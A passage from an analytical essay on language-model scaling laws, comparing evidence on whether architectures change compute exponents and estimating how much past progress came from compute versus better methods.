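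This is the best evidence that different recipes share a curve. It also changes how to interpret the slopes that Ruan and colleagues found. On their measure of general ability, ten times the compute added 0.52 for Llama 2, 0.43 for Qwen 1.5 and only 0.17 for Pythia. MMLU and GSM8K carry the most weight in that measure, and after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared all three families in the same way, their scores on those two benchmarks followed very similar trends. Part of the apparent efficiency was therefore probably familiarity with the tests.

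But preparing a model for the test also changes how it is trained. Training on 30 million tokens of multiple-choice data, a negligible addition to pretraining, raised many older models from chance accuracy to well above it. Any explanation of why scores rose has to include this gain from method, even if it is a shallow one.

The vanishing gap may also hide a real improvement. Llama 3 8B used about as much compute as Llama 2 70B and closely matched it, even though it was trained so far past the compute-optimal ratio that it should have done worse. This suggests that something in the newer recipe compensated.

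### Time and compute

A forecast based on past leading models can be wrong because compute and methods improved together. Suppose developers use the old recipe from the example at 10^22 FLOP one year and the new one at 10^23 FLOP the next, and the best score rises from 50% to 76%. A forecaster who plots these scores against compute can fit the same law to them, but with an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the fit also attributes the new recipe's gain to compute.

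The forecast for 10^24 FLOP is then 90%. It will come true if developers find another recipe that is ten times better again. If they don't, the score will be 84%. More generally, if compute grows by v powers of ten a year and the compute multiplier grows by w, a law with true exponent a will appear to have the exponent

a(1 + w/v)

In the example, v and w are equal, so the exponent doubles. The leading models' scores alone aren't enough to determine w, however smooth the curve through them.

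Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran into this problem from the other side. They forecast scores from a model's release date and compared the results with forecasts from compute. In each test they fitted the method to earlier models and checked it on later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. These were the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

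| Intermediate step | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Ruan's general ability measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best forecasts used the release date, although a later date does not itself make a model more capable. Pimpale and colleagues treat the date as a combined measure of better algorithms and more compute, which would explain why it can predict better than compute alone.

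The date predicts scores better than compute only among leading models. When the team fitted benchmark scores for all 38 models directly, predictions from compute were off by 10.2 points and those from the date by 14.6, presumably because developers release small and large models at the same time. There are also few leading models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the exact ranking may not hold. Still, the date's lower error among leading models shows that predicting scores well from compute doesn't prove that compute caused the progress, since the same reasoning would make the date a cause.

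One way to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods is to hold compute fixed and see whether scores rise over time. *Prescriptive Scaling* does this with thousands of models, most of them fine-tuned. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. If methods are improving, more than 2% of newer models should exceed the score estimated from older models with the same compute.

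On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the difficult science questions of GPQA, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models clearly exceeded the boundary. These early tests compared periods only about three months apart, so even steady improvement might have been small. But the old boundary also mostly held for 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, again except in mathematics.

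These results suggest that the best attainable scores on some tests depend on pretraining compute in a fairly stable way. The coverage test is lenient, though. A boundary that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the boundary that used compute. A separate fit in the same study holds parameter count fixed instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates, and the score on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94%. Some of this rise comes from scale, because developers trained later models on more text.

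The gains in mathematics may have come from better methods, or from developers using more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the study's measure of compute leaves out. The researchers don't claim that compute is the only driver, and they note that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary.

### What a forecast can settle

Single-recipe experiments show that a larger budget causes the higher score, because the researchers choose the budget and keep the recipe the same. A developer with a well-tested curve knows roughly how much that recipe's score will improve with more compute. But the curve doesn't show whether the money would be better spent on finding another recipe.

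If many model families share a curve, the choices on which they differ had little effect on the tests in question, over the budgets they used. This seems close to true for ordinary base models up to 2024, given the same preparation. It doesn't follow that a design none of them tried would also have little effect.

Defenders of scale can fairly say that critics have had years to produce such a design, and that a reliable curve is a clear target to beat. To show that a new design beats it, critics would need to train the old and new designs with several different amounts of compute, taking equal care over data and tuning, and compare the heights and slopes of the curves.

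## Whether a better architecture improves the return on compute

A new design can beat the standard transformer by lowering the coefficient of the scaling law, which cuts the compute needed by a constant factor, or by raising the exponent, which cuts it by a factor that grows with the budget. Supporters of the scaling-focused view can accept differences in coefficients. If nothing else differs, a laboratory with an old design can match a better one by using a fixed multiple of the compute, and cheaper chips will eventually cover the difference. If exponents differ, no fixed multiple is enough, and the laboratory with the worse design falls further behind as budgets grow.

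The evidence comes from loss on text or other fixed tasks, so it bears far more on how much performance a laboratory gets from its compute than on LeCun's or Sutton's complaint that language models learn the wrong kind of thing.

### A constant saving and a growing one

Suppose an old and a new design follow power laws without a floor and have the same loss, K, at 10^18 FLOP:

old: L = K × (C/10^18)^(−0.050)

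new: L = K × (C/10^18)^(−0.055)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute multiplier. If the new design uses compute C, the old one needs this many times as much:

(C/10^18)^(0.055/0.050 − 1) = (C/10^18)^0.1

The table compares this with another design that keeps the old exponent but has a 3.4% lower coefficient, which halves the compute it needs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from the higher exponent | Multiplier from the lower coefficient |
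|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10^18 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10^22 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 5.0 | 2 |

Below 10^18 FLOP, the design with the higher exponent does worse than the old one, so a researcher who tried it only on tiny models would drop it. At about 10^21 FLOP, it overtakes the design with the lower coefficient. The differences in loss are small throughout. The higher exponent lowers the loss by 2.3% at 10^20 FLOP and by about 8% at 10^25, so slightly worse tuning of one design could hide a real effect or create a false one.

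These exponents are realistic. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds that fits without a floor tend to give compute exponents near 0.05. One comparison in the survey changed only the network's initialisation rule, and the exponent rose from 0.051 with the standard rule to 0.056 with the new one. Better initialisation raised the exponent about as much as the whole new design did in the example, so anyone comparing architectures has to rule out effects like this.

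### Evidence that exponents barely move

The usual belief that architecture changes only the coefficient goes back to Hestness and colleagues. Besides their result for two recurrent language models, they compared two speech recognisers with very different components. Error fell with more data in both, and the exponents, about 0.299, matched to within 0.7%. An LSTM with four layers was about 1.5% less accurate than one with two, but extra data improved both by the same proportion. They suggested that researchers could therefore compare architectures on small datasets and expect the gaps to persist on large ones.

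Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested the idea on machine translation. They trained three designs with about 300 million parameters each: a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing, a hybrid with an LSTM for writing, and a single transformer trained like GPT. For each design they fitted

L(D) = a(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs, c depends on the model's capacity and a on the design. While data are the bottleneck, loss falls roughly as D^(−p), with p at about 1/4. The same p fitted all three designs. The data needed to make up for a worse design is then a fixed multiple, (a₁/a₂)^(1/p). A design whose a is 5% higher needs 1.05^4 ≈ 1.22 times as much data, whatever loss the developer is aiming for.

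One change to the data, training on sentences that another model had translated, did make the exponent considerably worse. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to very different architectures.

Both studies measured scaling exponents for data, not compute. The comparison of translation designs also held model size fixed, so it could not show whether one design made better use of extra parameters. The task was also easy for the LSTM, because the model rarely had to retain information for long. The largest training set had 512 million sentence pairs and 27.6 billion tokens, or about 54 tokens per pair.

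### Why exponents might be fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents follow from features that nearly all current language models share. They divide the reducible loss into three parts:

- The part due to unfinished training falls as one over the cube root of training time. Softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, causes this. Once a model is nearly certain of the next token, its outputs must change a lot to raise the probability slightly, and the signal for further adjustment fades.
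- The part due to limited width falls as one over the width, which is the length of the vectors the network works with. A network represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other.
- The part due to limited depth falls as one over the number of layers. Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel, as they do when people average many estimates.

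When each training step uses new text, data can stand in for training time, which gives

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The number of parameters N is about 12m²ℓ. At the best shape, width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, so the last two terms together shrink as N^(−1/3). With exponents of 1/3 for both size and data, the rule g = αβ/(α + β) gives a compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.17. This lies between the 0.15 implied by the original Chinchilla fit and the 0.18 implied by the corrected one. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute.

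On this theory, architecture and data affect only the coefficients, but these can still matter a great deal. If a developer always uses the best shape and the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to

c_D³ × c_m² × c_ℓ

Cutting c_D by 10% therefore saves 27% of the compute, compared with 19% for c_m and 10% for c_ℓ. The coefficients also determine the best shape, m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). For the Chinchilla models this ratio is about 64, although any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. Liu and Gore want researchers to measure how each coefficient responds to controlled changes in data, architecture and training settings. They think tuning the learning rate, batch size and optimizer may be one of the easiest ways to improve c_D.

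They checked the theory against the Chinchilla, Pythia and Farseer model families. In the main fits they fixed the exponents at the predicted values, so a good fit shows that the data allow those values but doesn't exclude nearby ones. When they let the exponent for training time vary, four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. These are close to 1/3, but a spread this wide could easily hide a 5% difference between two architectures.

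All three families are standard transformers, so the theory's boldest prediction remains untested. The theory predicts that looped models, which run the same layers more than once, and mixture-of-experts models should change the coefficients but not the exponents. Liu and Gore present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they hope that studying current models will help find a class with better exponents. In rival theories, including one in which a network learns the most frequently needed skills first, the exponents come from patterns in the data. In some of these theories, architecture can also change the exponent.

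### Evidence that exponents can move

The oldest counterexample is the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls faster with parameter count for transformers than for LSTMs, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to the transformer's use of long contexts. Their explanation agrees with the earlier finding that LSTMs kept up near the start of a passage and fell behind later. It also need not contradict the translation result, since the sentences there were short. Again, though, the exponent describes how loss falls with parameters rather than compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later fitted a separate compute exponent to each architecture.

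Transformers removed the LSTM's handicap with distant text. A similar improvement now would require the transformer to have a comparable handicap.

Exponents for a single quantity can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) found that performance improved much faster with the number of units when each unit's connections grew in proportion. That is useful for designing such a network, but a compute exponent describes how performance improves with compute when a developer scales everything together in the best way.

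*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including looped and mixture-of-experts transformers and designs based on convolution, and found that the best one changed with scale. Two scaling curves with the same exponent and the same floor never cross, so the architectures must have differed in their exponents, their floors or how well the settings suited each size. Small experiments alone are therefore an unreliable way to choose an architecture, although the speech and language results of 2017 had seemed to allow it.

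A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. According to Chen and colleagues, scaling laws that Krajewski, Ludziejewski and others fitted in 2024 predict that the compute advantage of these models over dense transformers grows with the compute budget. Choosing the size of the experts well increases the advantage. If this holds, it conflicts with the prediction that mixture-of-experts models change only the coefficients of the scaling law. But a growing advantage in fitted laws is weaker evidence than one measured over a wide range of compute budgets, and a comparison at equal compute leaves out the memory needed to hold all those parameters.

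*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes clearer cases from outside ordinary language modelling. In networks that predict the forces on atoms, building in the rule that rotating a molecule rotates its forces changes the exponents for parameters, data and compute. In another case, researchers trained networks on artificial languages with tree-like sentence structure. Convolutional networks, whose local filters match that structure, improved faster with scale than transformers.

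Sutton warns in his essay that built-in knowledge of this kind stops helping in the long run. In these experiments it changed the rate of improvement, at least over the scales tested. But the designers knew the exact structure of the problem, and nobody knows the structure of ordinary text that precisely.

### Growing a model during training

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues, at New York University and the company Q Labs, claimed to have raised the compute exponent for ordinary language modelling with two changes to the transformer. One is model growth, in which the network gets deeper partway through training. Their networks have a "prelude" that reads the text, a "core", and a "coda" that produces the prediction. The largest one trained like this:

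1. Training began with 8 prelude layers, two cores of 9 layers each, and 9 coda layers. That made 35 layers and 5.0 billion parameters.
2. Partway through, the program copied the trained cores, so that four ran in sequence. The network now had 53 layers and 7.4 billion parameters.
3. Training continued, with each core free to change independently.

Across the team's designs, the best time to add layers was between 50% and 80% of the way through training. Until then, each token passes through a shallower network that uses less compute, so the model can train on more text with the same total compute. Earlier research suggests that networks learn simple patterns first, in which case the extra layers would help little at the start.

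The other change, the boundary operator, addresses a weakness of deep transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector. The vector gets larger from layer to layer, so each addition is a smaller share of the total, and late layers can end up contributing very little. Before each core and again before the coda, the program replaces the running vector h with

Norm(h) + s·e

Norm scales the vector back to a standard size, e is the output of the prelude, and s sets how much of e to add back. Later layers can then contribute fully, and the original input remains available to them.

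To measure the effect, the team trained seven or eight models of each design on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with between about 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. These were the compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer:

| Design | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Standard depth, with boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper, with boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
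| Deeper, with boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a constant saving. Adding the boundary operator makes the saving increase with compute, and adding growth as well makes it increase faster. The fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the full design. On FineWeb-Edu, a different collection of web text, they are 0.1095 and 0.1146. Either pair implies that every tenfold increase in compute should raise the multiplier by 11–12%.

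On the FineWeb-Edu curves, the multiplier is 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, the budget of the 7.4-billion-parameter run. The curves project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25, which Chen and colleagues give as the budget of a modern pretraining run. Much of that advantage is already present at 10^20 FLOP, and the higher exponent raises it by a factor of only 1.7 over the next five powers of ten. By comparison, the team cites estimates that Muon, a recent optimizer, makes training about 1.4 times as efficient as the usual optimizer does at every scale.

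The proposed explanation is that standard transformers waste a larger share of their depth as they get deeper, and the best models for larger compute budgets are deeper. To check this, the team converted the running vector into a prediction after each layer and recorded the layer at which it came close to the final prediction. At 10^20 FLOP, this was layer 20 in the deeper transformer and layer 24 in the same network with the boundary operator. When the team made models wider but kept their depth fixed, the operator's saving stayed constant instead of growing, as expected if the explanation is right.

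When new text was plentiful, looping, which runs one core repeatedly, was worse by a roughly constant factor than giving each pass its own parameters. But when the team trained on the same 100 million tokens ten times, the best number of passes through the core rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. Adding passes matched the best result from adding parameters with less than half the compute, probably because extra parameters help a model memorise the repeated text. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that architecture may matter more to the return on compute if developers run short of new text.

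### How well the new result holds up

The measured multipliers are the most reliable part of the result because they compare how much compute two designs needed to reach the same loss, which doesn't require an estimate of the loss floor. The projection to 10^25 FLOP does require that estimate, and it extends a trend measured over two powers of ten across another five.

Another strength is that the team tuned each design separately, choosing its basic settings, ratio of tokens to parameters, moment of growth and rule for lowering the learning rate in larger models. When the team reused the standard transformer's settings, the boundary operator's effect on the exponent disappeared. Earlier studies that tested a new design with the old one's settings could have missed an improvement in the same way.

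Tuning could also have exaggerated the effect. As models grow, the standard transformer needs its learning rate lowered more steeply than most of the new designs do, so keeping every setting constant favors the new designs. The team corrected for this with rules fitted at three small sizes. For the standard transformer, those sizes ranged from 210 to 330 million parameters, and the team then applied the resulting rule to models of up to 1.8 billion. If that rule is slightly off, the error grows with size and looks like a difference in exponents. Every model also used the same batch size, although the best batch size may depend on scale.

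Some of the team's own checks make a large error of this kind less likely. Adjusting two further settings with scale changed the standard transformer's efficiency by at most about 3%, while the full design's multiplier rose by 19% between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. But when the team made the networks twice as deep for their width, the boundary operator's advantage stopped growing. All the main runs also used Muon, whose advantage over the usual optimizer shrank as networks became both wider and deeper. Muon may therefore work less well in deep networks, and the new design may partly be making up for that.

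The 7.4-billion-parameter run tested the fitted curve at eight times the largest compute budget used to fit it. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. On CORE, an average over 22 tasks corrected for guessing, it scored 0.387 against a forecast of 0.384. This is good evidence that the grown model's own curve continues to hold at that scale.

This result is weaker evidence about the gap between the designs. The team didn't train a standard transformer with the same budget, so the multiplier of 1.8 relies on extending the standard transformer's curve. At an exponent of about 0.11, that multiplier corresponds to a 6% gap in reducible loss. If the reducible loss at this budget is about 1 nat, the gap is 0.06 nats, and the forecast for the grown model was off by half that amount. A standard transformer might have beaten its forecast too.

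Chen and colleagues report that the grown model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE with roughly a twentieth of the compute. Most of that gain can't come from the architecture. Their curves imply that a standard transformer trained on the same data would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the grown model, depending on which size of GPT-3 it had to match. That leaves a factor of about five to eight for better data, a better optimizer and other changes since 2020. GPT-3's score is also an estimate from a separate evaluation, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative, not controlled.

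Other groups have had little time to repeat the work. The closest supporting result comes from another 2026 paper that Wang describes. In that paper, a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers twice improved faster with compute than one without the loop. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the loop may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues add that the paper used proprietary data, and looping alone did not raise the exponent in their own experiments.

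The growing advantage could still be consistent with fixed exponents. Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, and the small standard transformers have an exponent of 0.11, well below the law's 1/6. Part of the difference may come from how each team estimated the floor. But if the small models haven't yet reached the range where the law applies, the advantage could level off later.

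### An experiment that would settle it

The simplest next step would be to train the missing standard transformer at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That would replace an extrapolation with a measurement, but it couldn't show whether the exponents differ. At that budget, a constant multiplier of 1.6 and one that has risen to 1.8 imply losses that differ by only about 1% of the reducible loss, which is less than the likely error in the forecasts.

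A convincing test needs a wider range of compute. An independent team could train both designs with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, using the same data and retuning the learning rate and batch size at several sizes. The multiplier should stay at about 1.6 if the design changes only the coefficient, but should be about 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 respectively if it raises the exponent as much as the fits suggest. At 10^23 FLOP, the gap in reducible loss would be 5% in the first case and 8% in the second. The team should be able to measure that difference if it repeats the smaller runs to estimate how much results vary by chance. A multiplier that rose at first and then levelled off would support the defender's reply.

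The team should publish its forecasts for both designs before the largest runs. It should also repeat the comparison with a different optimizer, to check that the new design isn't merely correcting a problem with Muon. Each of the largest runs would use about 80 times as much compute as the 7.4-billion-parameter run, but only about a sixth of what Chinchilla used in 2022.

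## How much past progress came from compute and how much from methods

Since 2012, developers of language models have used far more compute and have also changed almost everything else about how they train. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate how many times more compute old methods need to match new ones, and how fast that multiple has grown. Published central estimates of its growth range from a factor of about 2 per year to about 60, partly because researchers measure different things.

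### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, on standard collections of text. For 231 of them they had everything they needed: size, amount of training data, publication date and test loss. They fitted the Chinchilla formula with one addition, which lets each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

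L = a/(N·e^(nt))^α + b/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d even if a developer's budget stays the same. The fits usually left out the floor because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

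By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Extending that trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. Later papers usually quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for 58% of the combined growth from compute and methods.

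They also compared pairs of models directly using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Bigger models and more data account for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and better methods account for 19%. Methods account for 41% of the improvement from the same network to a 2016 LSTM. Over all their comparisons, they put the share of methods at 5–40%.

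This favours the scaling-focused view, but the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no gain of even 10,000 times. Their formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. They made the same assumption for the transformer, and estimated that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale. Versions of the formula with changing exponents predicted held-out models nearly as well, so the data could not establish whether the savings depend on scale.

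### Whitfill's objection

The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this biases the result, because laboratories decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work.

The bias can go either way. If the labs with the best methods also collect the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data and underestimates progress in methods. If labs with better methods use less data because they need less, the fit overestimates that progress. In a simulation where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

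Whitfill suspects that the real estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly effect on loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent that is too small by a factor of nine makes the rate too high by the same factor. This factor applies to the growth rate, so if the whole estimate needed the same correction, the total would fall from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

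That correction is probably too large. The exponents differ partly because the 2024 fit has no floor. Omitting the floor lowers both the exponent and the yearly effect, so the ratio between them may not change much. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass argument. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

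### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

Whitfill prefers to address this problem with an experiment in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments on many of the main changes since the LSTM.

They began with ablations, replacing components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time, mostly with older alternatives. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

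| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing four of the changes made since 2017 would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

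Going from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times at this small scale. For changes it had not tested, the team used estimates from other papers of about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 290.

To look for the rest, they trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a "retro" transformer without the four newer components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29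 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute budgets, the fitted curves give a multiplier of about 77.

They calculated the value of the Chinchilla correction, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was right and that developers had followed the 2020 advice to favour model size over training data. By their equation, the correction gave almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 times at 10^23. The equation can't show how many developers followed that advice.

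Carried forward to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the pieces multiply to about 3,360:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The two large items make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the multipliers combine by multiplication. The reconstruction implies growth of about 2.1 times a year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It leaves out better data, which could explain some of the shortfall.

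The team counts the changes made since 2017 as independent of scale, but the exponents of the retro and modern transformers differ by about 4%. At that difference, the multiplier grows by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, almost exactly the growth Chen and colleagues reported for their new design. It is hard to dismiss one gap as negligible while treating a similar one as a discovery. In both cases, careful tuning matters more than the fitting error.

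### Why the rate depends on the reference model

When methods differ in their exponents and not just their coefficients, the measured speed of progress depends on which old model the researcher uses for comparison. If developers invented nothing more and only trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year, with compute growing at its historical rate, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because larger budgets widen the gap. Their efficiency relative to a dense transformer would stay at 2 times. After five years, a researcher comparing them with the LSTM would correctly report more than elevenfold progress, while one comparing them with the dense transformer would correctly report none.

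*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case with two formulas. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If progress in methods were entirely tied to scale, the formula might instead be

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better methods don't help until the budget grows. Many forecasts rely on the usual assumption. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, combines compute and methods into a single number and acknowledges that this misses differences between scales.

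### Why both sides can claim the transformer

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of reference. The published curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer imply these reducible losses, in nats:

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM | Modern transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

A million times more compute lowers the loss by about 2.03 with either design. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer lowers it by about 0.56 at either budget. By this measure, compute supplied 78% of the improvement and architecture 22%, within the range of the 2024 estimate. But to match the transformer, the LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute at the smaller budget and more than 1,000 times as much at the larger one, because by then added compute lowers its loss much more slowly.

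A supporter of the architecture-focused view can say that one invention accounted for most of a decade's progress in methods, and that a laboratory still using LSTMs could not have reached the same result by buying more compute. The many smaller improvements added little. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding new architectures of comparable importance.

A supporter of the scaling-focused view can answer that the invention needed a large compute budget to produce its gains. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods might amount to an efficiency gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years. On this view, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas was an old idea producing larger gains as compute budgets grew.

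Both claims fit the experiments because the gain came from architecture and compute together. The experiments do count against the strongest versions of these views, that architecture is a minor detail and that better methods deliver most of their savings regardless of scale.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

All this depends on runs that were tiny by current standards. The largest needed roughly 10^17 FLOP, estimated from the model sizes and the 40 tokens per parameter used in training. The total of 3,360 times is extrapolated to a compute budget about 100,000 times larger. The Epoch AI review describes an earlier version of this step as "heroically extrapolating".

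A small error in the exponents has a large effect over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper figure would more than account for the 22,000, but the lower would leave most of it unexplained. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the gain in both cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore goes too far when it says the experiments "show conclusively" that the standard model is wrong, because they support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

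The LSTM is another weak point in the comparison. It had only one layer. Two layers did worse at every size tested, but that might not hold in a much larger network. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little of this work for LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The passages were also only 128 tokens long, which gave transformers little chance to use distant text and may understate their advantage. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may overstate that advantage.

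### Cheaper copies and advances at the frontier

The 2024 estimate and the MIT experiments concern pretraining up to 2023. More recent estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect later stages of training. They measure two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that a model already has. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve if compute stayed the same.

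For the frontier, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed

capability = k·ln(F) + q

where F is training compute and q is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each with a shared recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by about 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. When they instead followed the models with the highest q at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the figure was 9.

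Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods supplied a little over half. This share is larger than in the 2024 study but very uncertain, because k comes from only 12 models. The estimated saving is 4 times a year with Llama 2 alone and 20 times with Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1 to 50 times, and methods' share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had too little data to test whether the saving depends on scale.

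Catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, looks faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to pass each of several score thresholds on a benchmark index. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gave about 60-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

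Copying a result takes fewer resources than discovering it, partly because developers can distill a stronger model and already know that the target is reachable.

The calculation also leaves out test-time compute, so it understates the total compute used by a model that reasons at length. In MIRI's own check, a Qwen3 model surpassed a Qwen2.5 model about seven and a half months older while using roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the Qwen3 model used many more tokens per answer and cost more to run.

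Single models can distort catch-up rates badly. At one threshold, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about a week later with far less estimated compute. The fitted rate there was 30,000 times a year, although nobody made that much progress in a week. (Removing Grok 3 did not make the trend at that threshold much less steep.)

Earlier estimates of progress in image recognition also depended heavily on the choice of threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. At these rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 per year for 60% accuracy and about 250,000 per year for 88%.

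| Estimate | What it measures | Saving in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1 times | not given as a yearly rate |
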